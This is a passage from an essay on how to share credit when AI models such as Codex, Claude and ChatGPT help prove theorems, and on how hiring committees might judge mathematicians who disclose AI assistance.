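Buckmaster also asked whether his prompts had helped OpenAI. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex throughout their work and believed their prompts were private. By his account, reported in Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him that the model had not had access to those prompts, but Bubeck would not say whether its training had involved user data.

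How to divide the credit depends on how the model came to use forcing:

- If the prompts shaped the model through training, Buckmaster and Alpöge contributed to OpenAI's proof, even if nobody there knew of their work.
- If OpenAI's staff pointed the model to forcing, some of the credit for the approach goes to them and less to the model.
- If the model came to forcing by itself from published papers, more of the credit goes to the model, and Buckmaster and Alpöge can claim only their own result on the Euler equations.

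A published record of OpenAI's prompts would show whether its staff suggested using forcing, but not what was in the training data. Researchers who share unpublished ideas with a model therefore have to rely on the company's word that it did not use them elsewhere.

### Hiring people who work with AI

Neither Parisi nor Zamponi needs the jamming paper to get a job, and readers who know Parisi's earlier work are likely to see his use of Claude as good judgement. If an unknown postdoc wrote that an AI model had "essentially derived the proof by itself", a hiring committee might wonder what the postdoc had done. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to receive more than their share of the credit for joint work.

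*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) presents five results in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, for which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced the key ideas and proofs, and names the person who proposed each problem. Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn that committees would punish honesty if they discounted theorems whose authors disclose AI help. If committees also cannot detect undisclosed help, candidates have a reason to hide it. Some may also keep their best ideas away from AI for fear of losing the credit. Acuaviva and Acuaviva would rather have committees judge a theorem on its mathematical merits, however its authors arrived at it.

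There is some evidence of a penalty for disclosing AI use, though it comes from automated reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that all the AI reviewers marked papers down when the disclosure said AI had done all the work, but found no sign that they did so when it said AI had assisted. The disclosure for the jamming proof falls somewhere between these cases.

Judging the theorem alone would remove the penalty, but a committee would still not know whom to hire. A theorem is equally useful whoever found it, but a hiring committee has to predict what a person will do next. Publication lists used to help with that because proving theorems took skill and time. An anonymous tenure-track mathematician, also on Planet Musings, reports solving enough open problems with GPT Pro in a month to fill ten papers in one semester. The mathematician thinks publishing them all would be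 "clearly wrong" and asks what to do instead to get tenure.

The mathematician suggests abolishing journals and having people earn credit by presenting and discussing proofs live, at workshops devoted to understanding what AI produces. Universities would then hire based on workshop participation, teaching, organising, outreach and letters of recommendation. Live discussion would separate career rewards from who had the idea. A candidate who got the jamming proof from Claude could say so openly and still do well by explaining why f(1 − f) works and why K needs its own argument.

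This would help people without a famous name, who could show their ability in person instead of hoping a committee will assume it. It would also reduce the advantage of those with the best access to AI. Strassler complains that some scientists get that access through personal connections.

But someone who understands a proof may not be able to find one or choose a good problem, so a committee that wants to hire for those abilities would have to test them too. Assessing people in person also takes a lot of time. The organisers of an October summit at Harvard, where 32 mathematicians recommended changes to reviewing and hiring, concede on Planet Musings that many of the changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty. If workshops have few places and organisers fill them based on recommendation letters and a supervisor's reputation, unknown researchers may never get to present.
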